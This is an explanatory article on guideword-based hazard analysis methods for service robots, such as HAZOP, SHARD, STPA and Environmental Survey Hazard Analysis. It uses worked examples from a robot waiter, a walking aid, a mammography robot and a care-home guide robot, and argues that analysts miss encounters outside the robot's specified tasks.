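# Guideword hazard analysis of service robots and the limits of listing interactions by hand

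## What guidewords and non-mission interactions are

Guideword hazard analysis is a family of methods that engineers use to look for the ways a machine could hurt someone, usually before they build it. Analysts go through a description of the machine part by part and apply a fixed list of prompt words, such as "no", "late" or "reverse", to each part to suggest what could go wrong there. The best-known method comes from the chemical industry. Engineers have since applied it to software, and *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots* (Seward, Bradley and Margrave, 1994) proposed a version for machines such as a robot excavator.

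Service robots are a harder case because they work in places that are open to the public. A robot waiter in a café takes an order, fetches the drink from the bar and carries it to the table. Serving drinks is its mission, and its designers will have described that job in detail. On the way to the table, it may meet a child who doesn't want to order anything, a guide dog, or a hole in the floor (examples from Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021, *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*). The robot has to get past all of these safely, but they have nothing to do with serving drinks, so a description of the job is likely to leave them out. Analysts who work only from that description are then likely to miss them.

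Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) named such encounters "non-mission interactions" in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*. They had found the gap through a trial analysis of a robot waiter at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2011.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, words that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The usual definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the general standard for machine design, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health", a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm.

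A heavy robot moving through a café is a hazard even when no one is near it. When a toddler steps into its path, the child is exposed to the hazard, which ISO calls a hazardous situation. The broken wrist that may follow is the harm. To estimate how probable that harm is, ISO has designers consider how much people are exposed (how many children play near the robot's route), how often a hazardous event occurs (how often the robot fails to stop in time), and what chance people have of avoiding or limiting the injury (whether a small child can get out of the way). The same hazard therefore carries a different risk in a café with a play corner than in a hotel bar at midnight.

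Seward and colleagues used "hazard" more narrowly, to mean a "non-standard situation" that could lead to an accident unless someone corrected it. By that definition, a robot driving normally is not a hazard until something departs from the plan. ISO's definition also covers dangers that are present throughout normal use. It suits service robots better, because a robot in perfect working order can still run over someone's foot.

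ISO's draft covers harm to people but not injury to domestic animals, though according to a note the same process would work for them. An analyst following the draft strictly would record the guide dog because its owner might trip or lose their guide, and would have to decide separately whether to protect the dog for its own sake.

### Preliminary hazard analysis

ISO sets a fixed order for the work. Designers first determine the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They then identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, decide whether that risk needs reducing, and reduce it if so. If they miss a hazard at the second step, they won't estimate its risk or guard against it later, except by luck.

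Preliminary hazard analysis is the first search for hazards. According to Dogramadzi and colleagues, it typically begins once the designers have an initial version of the requirements. By then they know what the robot should do, but they have not yet specified how it will move its arm or the details of its interfaces with the world around it. As those details settle, engineers repeat the search in more detail, under names such as functional hazard analysis and system hazard analysis. Starting early is useful because changing a requirement costs far less than changing a finished robot, but the analysts have only an abstract description of the machine to work from.

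That account can cover more than the machine. Seward and colleagues wanted five documents ready before the analysis of a construction robot began: its physical characteristics, its mission, its working environment, the safety criteria it had to meet, and the regulations that applied. For their excavator, the document on physical characteristics recorded that the slewing mechanism could apply up to 30 kilonewton-metres of torque. The environment document recorded that a fence around the site kept the public out, but that there was no physical barrier between the machine and the people working beside it.

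Under the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military projects, a contractor first draws up a preliminary hazard list from the initial concept and the accident records of similar systems. In the preliminary hazard analysis that follows, the contractor makes an initial rating of each hazard's severity and probability and proposes ways to remove it or reduce its risk. The contractor looks for hazards under twenty headings, including energy sources, software, inadvertent activation, human error, and "operating environment and constraints".

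The findings go into a hazard tracking system, a record that is updated as the design develops. Each entry lists the hazard's cause, its current and target risk levels, the chosen measures, the method of checking that they work, and the authority that accepted the remaining risk. For example, an entry about hot drinks spilling on customers might lead to a requirement for lids, and later to a test of the lids.

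### How a guideword works

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. A team of specialists takes a plant design and picks out its parameters, such as the flow in a pipe, the pressure in a vessel, the temperature, and the level of liquid in a tank. The team combines each parameter with each guideword and asks whether the combination means anything. For example, combining "flow" with "reverse" gives backflow, where liquid runs the wrong way along the pipe. One guideword applied to one element of the design is called a deviation.

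When the team finds a deviation, it asks what could cause it and what would follow. If a pump stops while the vessel downstream is under pressure, the vessel's contents may flow back into the storage tank and react with what is there. That deviation has a plausible cause and a serious consequence, so the team records it as a hazard and may recommend a one-way valve. Other combinations of guideword and parameter have no meaningful reading. In the sample table that Dogramadzi and colleagues reproduce, "flow" has a reading for each of the seven guidewords shown, while "temperature" has only two, too high and too low.

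The procedure is deliberately mechanical. Each guideword prompts a question that somebody who knows the plant has to answer, and the team has to discard many of the resulting hypothetical situations as unrealistic or trivial. Seward and colleagues point out that the procedure's success depends on accurate drawings and the team's expertise.

Guidewords written for chemical plants fit software awkwardly, because properties such as temperature don't apply to messages. Researchers at the University of York therefore surveyed cases of computer failure and drew up a new list for a related method, SHARD. Its six guidewords concern a service that one part of a system provides to another. Here are the two lists side by side, with the HAZOP words in the version Dogramadzi and colleagues used.

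| What departs from the intention | HAZOP | SHARD |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it happens | no or not | omission (absent when intended), commission (present when not intended) |
| Amount or value | more, less | coarse (an illegal value), subtle (a legal value, but wrong) |
| Make-up | as well as, part of | – |
| Direction or identity | reverse (the logical opposite), other than (complete substitution) | – |
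| Clock time | early, late | early, late |
| Order | before, after | – |

The distinction between coarse and subtle errors matters for robots because subtle errors are harder to detect. If the robot waiter's software passes on an order for table 900 in a café with twelve tables, a simple check will catch the error. The same check will miss an order for table 7 that should have gone to table 8, and the robot will set off for the wrong table.

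Analysts can apply guidewords to a machine's functions or to its interfaces. A function-oriented analysis examines how each function could fail. An interface-oriented analysis, such as HAZOP, examines how each flow across the machine's boundary (fluid, force, energy or data) could be wrong. SHARD combines elements of both. Dogramadzi and colleagues treat the two approaches as equivalent for safety, because an internal fault that changes nothing at the boundary cannot hurt anyone.

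However, both directions start from a model of the machine. An analyst can apply "late" to the robot's braking function and find that the robot might hit something, but the word doesn't suggest that a guide dog could be what it hits.

### Mission tasks and non-mission interactions

Dogramadzi and colleagues define mission tasks as the tasks a robot must perform to fulfil its intended function. Designers usually find them by breaking the job into steps and sub-steps. For the robot waiter, these include taking the order, picking up the drink and approaching the customer.

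Non-mission tasks are everything else the robot has to do to stay fit for work and prevent hazards, whether or not it is on a job, such as stopping for a child. A non-mission interaction is a foreseeable encounter with something in the surroundings that is not part of the robot's intended function, such as the encounter with that child. The analyst lists these encounters, many of which are harmless, and then asks which could injure someone.

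The original definition uses both purpose and frequency to separate mission from non-mission interactions, and the two tests can classify the same interaction differently. Dogramadzi and colleagues describe mission interactions as likely to occur on most jobs, and non-mission interactions as foreseeable but infrequent. A robot waiter will pass people who have ordered nothing on nearly every trip, but those encounters are not part of serving drinks. A customer leaving before the drink arrives may be rare, but it concerns the delivery, and the Bristol team included it among the waiter's tasks. Purpose is the more useful test. It also gives the same result after designers add a requirement such as "avoid dogs", because avoiding dogs is still not the reason anyone bought the robot.

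General machine safety practice partly covers non-mission interactions. ISO requires designers to identify foreseeable hazards that are "not directly related to tasks", and counts visitors and members of the public, including children, among the people a machine may endanger. (ISO uses "task" for something a person does at or near the machine, while Dogramadzi and colleagues use it for something the robot does.) ISO's examples of hazards unrelated to tasks are earthquakes, lightning, heavy snow, noise, a machine breaking up and a burst hydraulic hose. Most of these are hazards for a machine that stays in one place. A robot that moves around will encounter many more hazards, and more ordinary ones, but ISO's requirement gives designers no method for listing them.

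### Automatic and autonomous machines

Designers have often been able to overlook non-mission interactions because other people handled them. Harper and Caleb-Solly observe that human operators usually deal with these interactions by supervising the machine, or that engineers constrain its surroundings until the remaining interactions are few enough to control. A factory can put a robot behind a fence, out of reach of children and dogs. A driverless railway runs on its own track, and its operators can watch for anything that does not belong there.

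Dogramadzi and colleagues base a proposed definition of autonomy on this. In their terms, an automatic machine performs its mission tasks without human intervention, but its design makes no provision for anything else. An autonomous machine must handle non-mission interactions by itself in an unprepared environment. Their examples are robot waiters in cafés and wheeled rovers on other planets. They also treat autonomy as a matter of degree, so a machine is more autonomous the more non-mission interactions it must handle without supervision or a prepared environment. The robot excavator, fenced off from the public but not from the builders, would fall somewhere in the middle. The scale is only qualitative, and it would be hard to quantify because nobody can count interactions that haven't been listed.

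This is narrower than the usual meaning of "autonomous". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of the main safety standard in the field, defines a robot as being in autonomous mode when it "accomplishes its assigned mission without direct human intervention". A welding robot in a locked cage could meet that definition, but the Bristol proposal would class it as automatic. That label is more informative for finding hazards, because analysts can tell from it whether they need to consider only the robot's job.

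Robot standards follow a similar division. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which covers industrial robots, excludes service robots to which the public can have access. A working draft from April 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers requirements common to both fields and defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. Where the public can walk in, designers can't rely on a fence to keep people away from the robot.

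Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded that analysts of an autonomous robot need an extra step, finding the non-mission interactions, before they turn to internal failures in the traditional way. They expected this step to dominate the development effort because non-mission tasks might well make up the great majority of what the robot has to do. They based that estimate on their impressions from the analysis sessions, not on a count. If it is even roughly right, the choice between a supervised robot and an autonomous one is partly financial. A café owner can pay staff to watch the robot, or pay the manufacturer to anticipate interactions such as an encounter with a dog.

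Their own method, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), uses guidewords that classify the robot's surroundings instead of its functions. They believed it could support a designer's claim to have taken all reasonably foreseeable steps to find hazards, as long as the robot was fairly simple and its surroundings predictable. They expected listing interactions by hand to become "prohibitively expensive" as robots took on more tasks and worked in more kinds of places. A designer therefore needs to know how to do the search, when it becomes too large to finish by hand, and what anyone can honestly claim about the robot's hazards afterwards.

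## Applying guidewords to the robot's specified tasks

The Bristol trial of 2011 began as an ordinary hazard analysis. Researchers at the laboratory were contributing to ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, and wanted to know whether analysing a plausible robot would add to the standard's list of hazards common to many designs. Dogramadzi and colleagues designed a robot waiter in enough detail to analyse, but did not plan to build it. They then applied an existing method from conventional industry, partly to see how well such methods suited autonomous machines.

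### The waiter's tasks and assumptions

The team modelled the waiter using hierarchical task analysis, in which designers put the system's overall goal at the top, divide it into tasks and sub-tasks, and write a plan at each level for the order of the steps. The waiter's goal, Task 0, was "Deliver Ordered Drink to Customer". The robot waits in a set place and scans the room for a customer, goes over to take an order, gets the drink from the bar, delivers it, and asks whether everything is satisfactory. The team also included some ways the service could fail, such as the bar not having the drink.

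Next, the team worked out what kind of processing each task would need. They had no software to inspect, so they used a reference model from NASA Goddard with separate parts for sensing, modelling the world, executing tasks and moving. This let them name a likely cause of a failure, such as a sensor fault or an error in the robot's map, before anyone had designed either.

They also wrote down what they were taking for granted:

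- **The robot.** It has one arm and carries drinks in an internal compartment. It serves one drink at a time, and only when a customer calls it.
- **The drinks.** A bartender puts them in known places on the bar. They come in a stiff cup with a lid or in a plastic bottle, without handles, and the robot treats hot and cold drinks alike.
- **The building.** The floor is flat, on a single storey. Spills on the bar drain away or staff clean them up promptly, so they never reach the main floor.
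- **The venues.** The team had five in mind: a laboratory lounge, a restaurant, a bar, the demonstration area of a robotics conference, and a home.

Assumptions like these keep an analysis manageable, and they do no harm if someone checks them before the robot goes into service. But they also exclude hazards from the analysis before anyone has applied a guideword. Assuming a flat floor may be reasonable for a laboratory lounge, but many homes have stairs. The list also names five venues without describing who or what the robot might meet there.

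### Picking up a drink

The analysts, who also wrote the paper, held six sessions between April and June 2011. They applied the six SHARD guidewords to each element of the model in turn and discussed the consequences of each failure. They chose SHARD because its guidewords suit both the functions and the interfaces in their model. They entered the results in a worksheet with columns for the failure, the robot's operating phase, the consequence, the cause, any corrective action, and the resulting design recommendation or safety requirement.

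The published fragment covers Task 3.2, "Pick Up Drink", in which the robot picks up one drink of the requested type and puts it in its compartment. The only guideword shown is "omission". The team broke this down into nine failures, although on its face it suggests only one, the robot not picking up the drink. Five of the nine are below.

| What fails | Consequence | The team's response |
|---|---|---|
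| The arm doesn't move | Loss of service, with no effect on safety | None needed |
| The wrist goes to the wrong place on the bar | The robot knocks over other drinks | An assumption that spills stay on the bar |
| The arm drives into the bar | Damage to the arm or the bar, spilled drinks, and possibly further hazards from the damaged arm | Proximity sensors around the arm |
| The gripper holds the cup too weakly | The cup slips out, over the bar or later over the floor | Pressure sensing separate from the task controller, conical cups, soft-touch sensors |
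| The compartment door doesn't open | The arm smashes into the door, spilling the drink on the floor and perhaps leaving sharp pieces there | If the robot spills a drink away from the bar, it stops and signals the spill |

If the robot grips the cup too weakly, the drink can spill onto the bar, where the team had assumed it would do no harm, or onto the floor if the cup slips later. The team listed four possible causes: a controller fault, a sensor fault, an error in the robot's model of the cup or its surroundings, and a gripper motor fault. One of their remedies was a pressure sensor that works independently of the task controller. This makes sense because a check run by the same controller that caused the weak grip might miss it.

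Another row led to a requirement for the gripper's shape. If the robot grips the cup in the wrong position, the cup can spin and spill, so the team required a design that prevents spinning and suggested four fingers. An engineer can build and test such a gripper. Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded that the analysis had produced useful safety requirements, much as it would for a non-robotic system.

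However, all nine failures happen at the bar, and none of the entries mentions a person. The only consequences listed are spilled drinks, damaged equipment and sharp pieces on the floor. A spill would injure someone only if they walked through it, and the severity would depend on whether they were a waiter in work shoes or a toddler in socks.

### Why the team could not rate the consequences

As the sessions went on, the team spent less time on how the robot's parts might fail and more on where the robot was and what was around it, because they often couldn't judge how serious a failure would be until they knew what the robot might run into.

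For example, a robot might cross a room too fast because of a control error or a motor failure. If it hits a chair, the chair falls over, but the same failure could seriously injure a child. The designers may therefore need to add safety features to make a collision with a child less likely.

No SHARD guideword leads from that failure to the child unless the child is already in the model. An analyst may still think of a child, as the Bristol team did, but that depends on the analyst's imagination, not the method. Dogramadzi and colleagues reported that the guidewords had exposed a comprehensive range of internal errors. Outside the robot, the guidewords brought up only things that the waiter's job already involved.

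The trial is modest evidence. The team analysed only part of one paper design, because applying every guideword to every element would have taken too long, and they didn't count the hazards that the guidewords missed. They say the problem emerged from their discussions and can't be seen in the worksheet, and they went on to propose a new method. But the limit on what the guidewords can suggest doesn't depend on the trial, and readers can check it against the guideword list.

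The team saw the same gap in other people's analyses. One concerned MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps patients stand up and walk, and can also drive itself across a room to a seated patient. The published hazards all came from normal operation, and none involved unrelated things that might be in the robot's way. Another group used HAZOP on a therapeutic robot for disabled children. They considered how the child and the robot would interact, but nothing outside the predefined tasks.

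### HAZOP-UML

The MIRAS analysis used a method developed at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) gives the fullest description of the method. In ordinary HAZOP, the team decides which parameters to examine, and a poor choice weakens the rest of the analysis. Guiochet instead takes the parameters from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation that software engineers use to describe systems.

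HAZOP-UML uses three kinds of diagram. A use case describes a service the robot provides, such as helping a patient to stand, and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A sequence diagram shows, in order, the messages that pass between the robot and the people using it. A message can be a physical action, such as gripping a handle. A state machine shows the robot's operating modes and what makes it switch between them.

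The standing-up service has nine conditions. Four must hold before it starts, including that the robot is in front of the patient and that its battery has enough charge. Three must hold throughout, including that the patient keeps hold of both handles. Two must hold at the end, including that the patient is standing. Guiochet applies six guidewords to every condition: "no", "other than", "as well as", "part of", "early" and "late". This gives the analyst 54 deviations to consider.

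Combining "no" with "the robot is in front of the patient" describes a patient trying to stand while the robot is in the wrong place. The patient may have to strain and may fall. When "no" is applied to the battery condition, the robot starts to lift the patient without enough charge and stops partway, and the patient loses balance. Guiochet notes that the patient would most probably drop back onto the seat, but records a possible fall and recommends working out the worst-case power consumption beforehand. With "other than", the battery has enough charge but the robot detects it as low and refuses to start. The patient is confused but unhurt, so the analyst makes no recommendation.

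Messages have more properties that can go wrong: their order, timing, sender and receiver, conditions, and values. For instance, the patient starts standing up by applying a force to the handles, and the guideword "more" gives a force higher than intended. In the state machine, the robot sends an alarm when the patient has a physiological problem, and "late" gives an alarm that comes after the patient needed it.

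Guiochet reports results from three projects. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI involved a mobile robot with an arm, working among people in factories and workshops. MIRAS involved the walker, intended for elderly care centres. In each project one analyst (an engineer, a doctoral student and a postdoctoral researcher respectively) drew the diagrams, had robotics and domain experts check them, and went through the deviations. A colleague then revised the results, and the experts reviewed the lists of hazards and recommendations.

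| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Conditions in the use cases | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Deviations analysed from conditions | 297 | 317 | 324 |
| Deviations interpreted from conditions | 179 | 134 | 65 |
| Sequence diagrams | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Messages in the diagrams | 91 | 52 | 122 |
| Deviations analysed from messages | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
| Deviations interpreted from messages | 589 | 163 | 87 |
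| Hazards found | 21 | 16 | 28 |
| Effort in person-months | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |

An "analysed" deviation is one the analyst considered, and an "interpreted" deviation is one the analyst found meaningful. The MIRAS analyst also applied the guidewords to a state machine with nine states and 19 transitions, which added 215 analysed deviations. The effort stayed low partly because Guiochet kept the diagrams simple.

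The number of deviations is a poor predictor of how many hazards an analyst will find. The PHRIENDS analyst interpreted about 45% of the deviations in the table and found 21 hazards, while the SAPHARI analyst interpreted about 6% and found 28. Both the robots and the analysts differed, so the counts can't show which caused the difference in results. Many deviations also lead to the same hazard. In MIRAS, "fall of the patient due to imbalance caused by the robot" appeared 98 times across the three kinds of diagram.

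The hazard totals also depend on wording. The MIRAS list counts falls caused by the robot separately from falls with other causes because they need different treatment. An analyst who merged the two entries would report 15 hazards instead of 16 from the same findings. Guiochet says choosing the right level of description takes considerable expertise, and treats this as the method's main limit.

### Comparison with a preliminary hazard analysis

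For MIRAS, Guiochet compared HAZOP-UML with a separate preliminary hazard analysis that a safety analyst and robotics experts had carried out in a workshop. HAZOP-UML identified 16 hazards, including all eight that the workshop had found.

The additional hazards included the robot failing to switch to a safe mode after detecting a problem, frequent false alarms, and the patient falling without an alarm going off. Two others concerned people other than the patient. The robot could collide with them, or it could get in the way of medical staff during an intervention, which could matter a great deal in an emergency. The hazard of obstructing medical staff came up only once, during the use-case analysis.

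The use cases and the sequence diagrams each exposed hazards that the other missed. The state machine exposed no new hazards but led to some different safety recommendations.

This is good evidence that working through a detailed model finds more hazards than a workshop discussion, at least for one robot. It can't show what both methods missed, because Guiochet had no independent record of the walker's hazards, such as hospital accident reports, to check the results against.

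The result also partly answers the Bristol team's criticism of MIRAS. The 2016 list includes people the robot isn't there to serve, and the guidewords did better than the workshop at finding them. However, medical staff appear in the MIRAS diagrams as people who use the system, so an analyst working through those diagrams would come across them. The analyst would have to identify a visitor's dog or a wet floor some other way.

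The diagrams and worksheets don't explicitly record the conditions in which the robot works, so the same scenario is recorded identically for bright and dim light, even though the deviations and their consequences might differ. Guiochet describes this as an open problem. The method also leaves out general machine hazards such as electrocution and explosion, which existing standards already cover, and he advises using it alongside other techniques.

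### STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is based on the idea that a system can hurt someone even when every component works as designed, because the components may act on each other at the wrong moment or on wrong information. Analysts therefore model the system as controllers, which can be software or people, that send commands to a process and receive feedback from it.

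The analysts then look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to danger in a particular context. A command can be unsafe because a controller gives it when it shouldn't, fails to give it when it should, gives it too early or too late, or keeps it going for the wrong length of time. For example, a command to drive away comes too early if a customer is still lifting a cup from the robot waiter's tray. The analysts next ask why this could happen (perhaps the robot can't sense the customer's hand) and write a constraint to prevent it.

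These four forms closely resemble the SHARD guidewords, but analysts apply them to commands instead of to every function or message. Guiochet also writes that STPA, unlike HAZOP-UML, doesn't model scenarios, and that it involves more work tracing the chain from cause to consequence, whereas HAZOP-UML is meant only to find hazards and hazardous situations. He also thinks that representing a robot's user as a "controller" is unclear when describing how people and robots interact.

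STPA also treats the environment differently. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident when combined with "worst-case environment conditions". This is narrower than ISO's "potential source of harm", but it can save the analyst some work. If a robot is moving too fast to stop within the distance its sensors cover, an STPA analyst can call that a hazard without listing everyone who might step in front of it. The resulting speed constraint protects both the child and the guide dog, but it doesn't help with dangers the analyst hasn't recognised, such as a wet floor that lengthens the robot's stopping distance.

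### A robot for mammography

Recent work often combines STPA with guidewords. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a two-armed research prototype that holds patients in position during a breast X-ray. Some patients can't hold the position themselves, and the radiation prevents staff from staying beside them to help.

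The team mapped the whole procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with relevant disabilities. The resulting diagram has 18 actions and decisions, from starting up the system to releasing the patient. They then applied SHARD to each, using five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and "value", which covers any wrong value. This gives 90 combinations, of which 77 appear in the worksheet. The team left out the other 13, such as those where "early" would add little to a purely logical check.

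One row combines the guideword "early" with taking the X-ray. The machine fires before the patient and the robot's arms are still, so the image is poor and the patient needs a second dose of radiation. The team rated this as a high hazard. It contributed to a new requirement that the X-ray stay locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms have stopped moving, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed.

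The team used STPA only for people's actions, since SHARD had already covered technical faults. They found 35 unsafe control actions, each by either the radiographer or the patient. In one, the radiographer approves a planned arm movement without checking its safety margins. They also listed seven errors that could happen at any stage, such as misreading the system's status or trusting the automation too much. Based on both analyses, they tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight.

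Stefanakos and colleagues concluded that many of the hazards came from poor timing, premature actions and people misunderstanding what the system was doing, rather than from failed components. The worksheets support this, but the team was bound to find many such hazards because they chose to study a workflow and restricted STPA to human actions. Many rows in the SHARD worksheet do begin with a failed sensor or a bad calibration. The team acknowledge that they worked from a modelled procedure, not a deployed robot, and that their severity ratings are qualitative.

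Even this careful model is incomplete. In the team's own description of a typical session, the patient stays in her wheelchair and a carer may help the radiographer to position her, but neither worksheet mentions the wheelchair or the carer. The chair could roll as the arms push against the patient, or the carer could reach in while the arms are moving. A screening room is about as controlled a place as a service robot will ever work in, and the people in it are few and known in advance. A café contains many more things that a model could omit.

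Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) had earlier used the same combination in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, applying SHARD with UML to the robot's operation and STPA to the person's actions. They judged from the existing literature that no available technique comprehensively covers the risks of physically assistive robots in complex, unpredictable settings. Their simplified test scenario assumed that the person followed the planned dressing sequence, and it left out many outcomes that could result from unexpected behaviour or from the surroundings.

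They also give an example of an action that can protect or injure, depending on the situation. Safety standards frequently recommend an emergency stop to prevent collisions, but if a robot stops suddenly while someone has one arm in a jacket, or while it is helping them keep their balance, the stop may hurt them.

### Do these methods prompt for things outside the model?

All of these methods work well for people and objects that are part of the robot's task. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident at a chess tournament in Moscow in which a robot broke the finger of a seven-year-old. The likely causes it reports included an inadequate risk assessment and a lack of sensors to detect people. The child was the robot's opponent, so any description of the task would have included a player.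 Applying the guideword "early" to the player's move would have led an analyst to consider a hand on the board while the arm was still moving. The analyst would have been much more likely to miss a spectator reaching over to straighten a piece, because spectators have no part in the game.

Changing the guidewords can reveal new kinds of harm, but doesn't by itself add new things to the model. In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) looked for ethical hazards by applying words such as "more" and "opposite" to what users expect of an assistive robot. In a small trial with themselves as participants, they found hazards missing from the relevant British standard, such as users starting to doubt their own feelings because the robot keeps suggesting that they are lonely.

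A few of the prompts do direct the analyst to the robot's surroundings. In HAZOP-UML, "as well as" means that a condition holds along with other, unexpected ones. An analyst could apply it to "the robot is in front of the patient" and think of a walking stick lying between them. The PHRIENDS analyst considered 41 deviations of this kind for the use cases and found a meaning for 23. Guiochet gives only the totals, so it isn't clear how many of the 23 involved the surroundings. STPA has a similar prompt. A diagram of possible causes in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2017) includes an "unidentified or out-of-range disturbance" acting on the controlled process.

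These prompts remind analysts that something unexpected may be there, but analysts still have to work out what it is. A team that has been discussing cups and grippers may well think of something similar, such as another cup. Newer methods haven't removed this difficulty. The technique that Hamrikova and colleagues proposed in September 2026 still begins by breaking the job into tasks and applying HAZOP guidewords to them, which suits the simulated assembly workstation they tested it on better than it would suit a café. For the café, Dogramadzi and colleagues used new guidewords aimed at the robot's surroundings.

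## Applying guidewords to the robot's surroundings

Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA) starts from the café instead of the robot. Analysts list what the robot could meet there, work out how it should deal with each thing, and ask what would happen if it didn't. The list includes dogs and puddles as well as customers and tables, because ESHA covers encounters whether or not they are part of the robot's job.

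Without guidewords, a survey like this would be little more than brainstorming. But words such as "furniture" and "pets" would be poor guidewords, because nobody could tell when the list was long enough. The Bristol team wanted a few categories broad enough to cover everything around the robot. Analysts would then have to think of the reasonably foreseeable examples in each category, because nobody can list every possible encounter in advance.

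### Classifying things by how the robot senses them

The team decided to classify things by abstract properties, such as the shape they present to the robot's sensors. Harper and Caleb-Solly later explained that analysts could never finish listing the contents of an unbounded environment, but the robot has a boundary, and anything it reacts to must first register on its sensors. They had mainly vision in mind, so some of the guidewords describe things as points or lines.

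Dogramadzi and colleagues also thought that such categories might suit engineers who design safety mechanisms. For example, a robot can stop for a long, thin object lying across its path without identifying it as a walking stick or an umbrella. They admitted that their choice of categories was arbitrary, and proposed to judge it by whether analysts found it helpful.

The scheme first separates the background, such as floors, walls and lighting, from the objects in it. It then sorts the objects by shape and by how they move. A rolling ball is a simple object because it has no goal, while the dog chasing it is an agent because it has one.

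The table below gives all the guidewords. The examples come from a list that a master's student drew up in 2012 for a robot that would guide residents around a care home.

| Group | Guideword | What it covers | Examples from the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Terrain areas | Kinds of place | Bedrooms, corridors, lifts, staircases |
| | Terrain surfaces | What the robot drives on | Carpet, polished tiles, varnished wood |
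| | Terrain features | Fixed parts of the place | Walls, automatic doors, full-height windows, mirrors |
| | Ambient conditions | Background conditions that change | Sunlight, heat, humidity, draughts, leaking gas, salty air near the coast |
| | Other | Any background feature that the four guidewords above miss | None listed |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point | Things the robot senses as a single point | Lamps, loudspeakers, cookers, washing machines |
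| | Linear | Things it senses as a line | Carpet edges, cables, doorsteps, coat stands, the edges of stairs |
| | Surface | Things it senses as a surface | Spilt water, food or beads, television screens, freshly cleaned floors |
| | Volumetric | Things it senses as having volume, whether immovable, movable or moving without a purpose | Bookcases, small chairs, waste bins, ventilation fans, things falling off tables |
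| Agents | Automatic systems | Machines that perform only their mission tasks | One joint list with the next row: cleaning robots, robot pets, semi-autonomous wheelchairs |
| | Autonomous systems and other robots | Machines that also handle non-mission tasks | As above |
| | Animals | Living things with goals but, in the team's terms, without sentience | Cats, birds, rabbits, guide dogs, exotic pets |
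| | Humans | Living things with goals and sentience | Residents, cleaners, visitors, people on stretchers, children playing with the robot |

Most people would call a dog sentient, so the line between animals and humans is odd. The team noted that these subcategories are not authoritative outside the analysis. For finding hazards, it only matters that analysts consider both animals and humans.

The categories follow the robot's senses, so some entries may look misplaced. The student listed a washing machine under "point", despite its size, because it is a source of noise, and cookers because they are a source of smells. The student also listed water on the floor twice, once as an ambient condition and once as a surface obstacle. Such overlaps take the analyst a little extra time but do not cause hazards to be missed.

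The team included the guideword "other" because the four before it don't logically exhaust the background. They hoped it would at least remind analysts to keep looking, although it doesn't indicate what to look for. They argued that the remaining categories do cover everything, but that claim needs to be examined separately.

With these guidewords, the analyst relies less on imagination to think of the guide dog in the café. An analyst who reaches "animals" and asks which ones might come into a café will probably soon think of dogs, and then of guide dogs, since many cafés that turn away pets admit guide dogs.

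### From a feature to a safety requirement

The analysts work through a checklist in three parts, one for each group in the table. Each part contains questions to guide them and some examples, which the team didn't mean to be complete. Harper (2022), in *Perspectives on Functional Safety Assurance of Construction Robots and their Human-Robot Interaction*, condensed the procedure into three steps:

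1. Survey the environment for every feature, intended or not, that might require an interaction.
2. For each feature, identify the interactions the robot needs, either to carry out its mission or simply to survive.
3. Identify the harmful events that the feature could lead to, the interactions that would avoid them, and the design features that would make those interactions possible.

"Interaction" has a broad meaning here that includes avoiding things. For example, the robot needs to go round a hole in the floor, and a hazard arises if it fails to.

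The analysts record their results in a worksheet with a reference number for each row and six other columns. The "object" column names the feature, which may be part of the background, an obstacle or an agent. "Interaction details" describes what the robot does about the feature in normal operation. The next two columns give the type of failure, or a keyword for it, and its details. The last two give the consequence and the safety measures, and these measures become requirements for the robot's design.

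Participants in one of the trials used three keywords for the type of failure: "failure to interact", "too little interaction" and "too much interaction". They applied them to a search-and-rescue robot that has to approach burning rooms. The robot might never find the fire, might not go close enough, or might drive into it. These keywords closely resemble the HAZOP guidewords "no", "less" and "more". ESHA therefore keeps HAZOP's idea of a deviation, but analysts apply it to the robot's interaction with a particular feature that the survey has already identified.

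Dogramadzi and colleagues were concerned only with finding hazards, so the worksheet has no column for how likely or severe the harm would be. Designers have to rate the risks separately.

### A staircase in the care home

The care-home robot waits at a fixed spot until a resident calls it. It asks where the resident wants to go, plans a route on its built-in map, and sets off at the resident's walking pace. The resident keeps a hand on top of the robot so that its touch sensors can detect whether the resident is keeping up or has let go. Here is the student's row for a staircase, lightly reworded.

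| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Staircase |
| Interaction details | The robot has wheels and can't climb stairs. It recognises stairs as a wall. |
| Type of failure | The robot fails to notice the stairs. |
| Failure details | The robot tries to go forward. |
| Consequence | The robot falls down the stairs. It breaks, damages property or hits the user. Its wheels may keep running on the spot and burn someone. |
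| Inherent safety measures | Use safe materials for the wheels. Make the robot taller than a stair. Choose a care home without stairs. Put a baby gate at the start of the stairs, a soft cover on their edges and a caution sign on the wall. |
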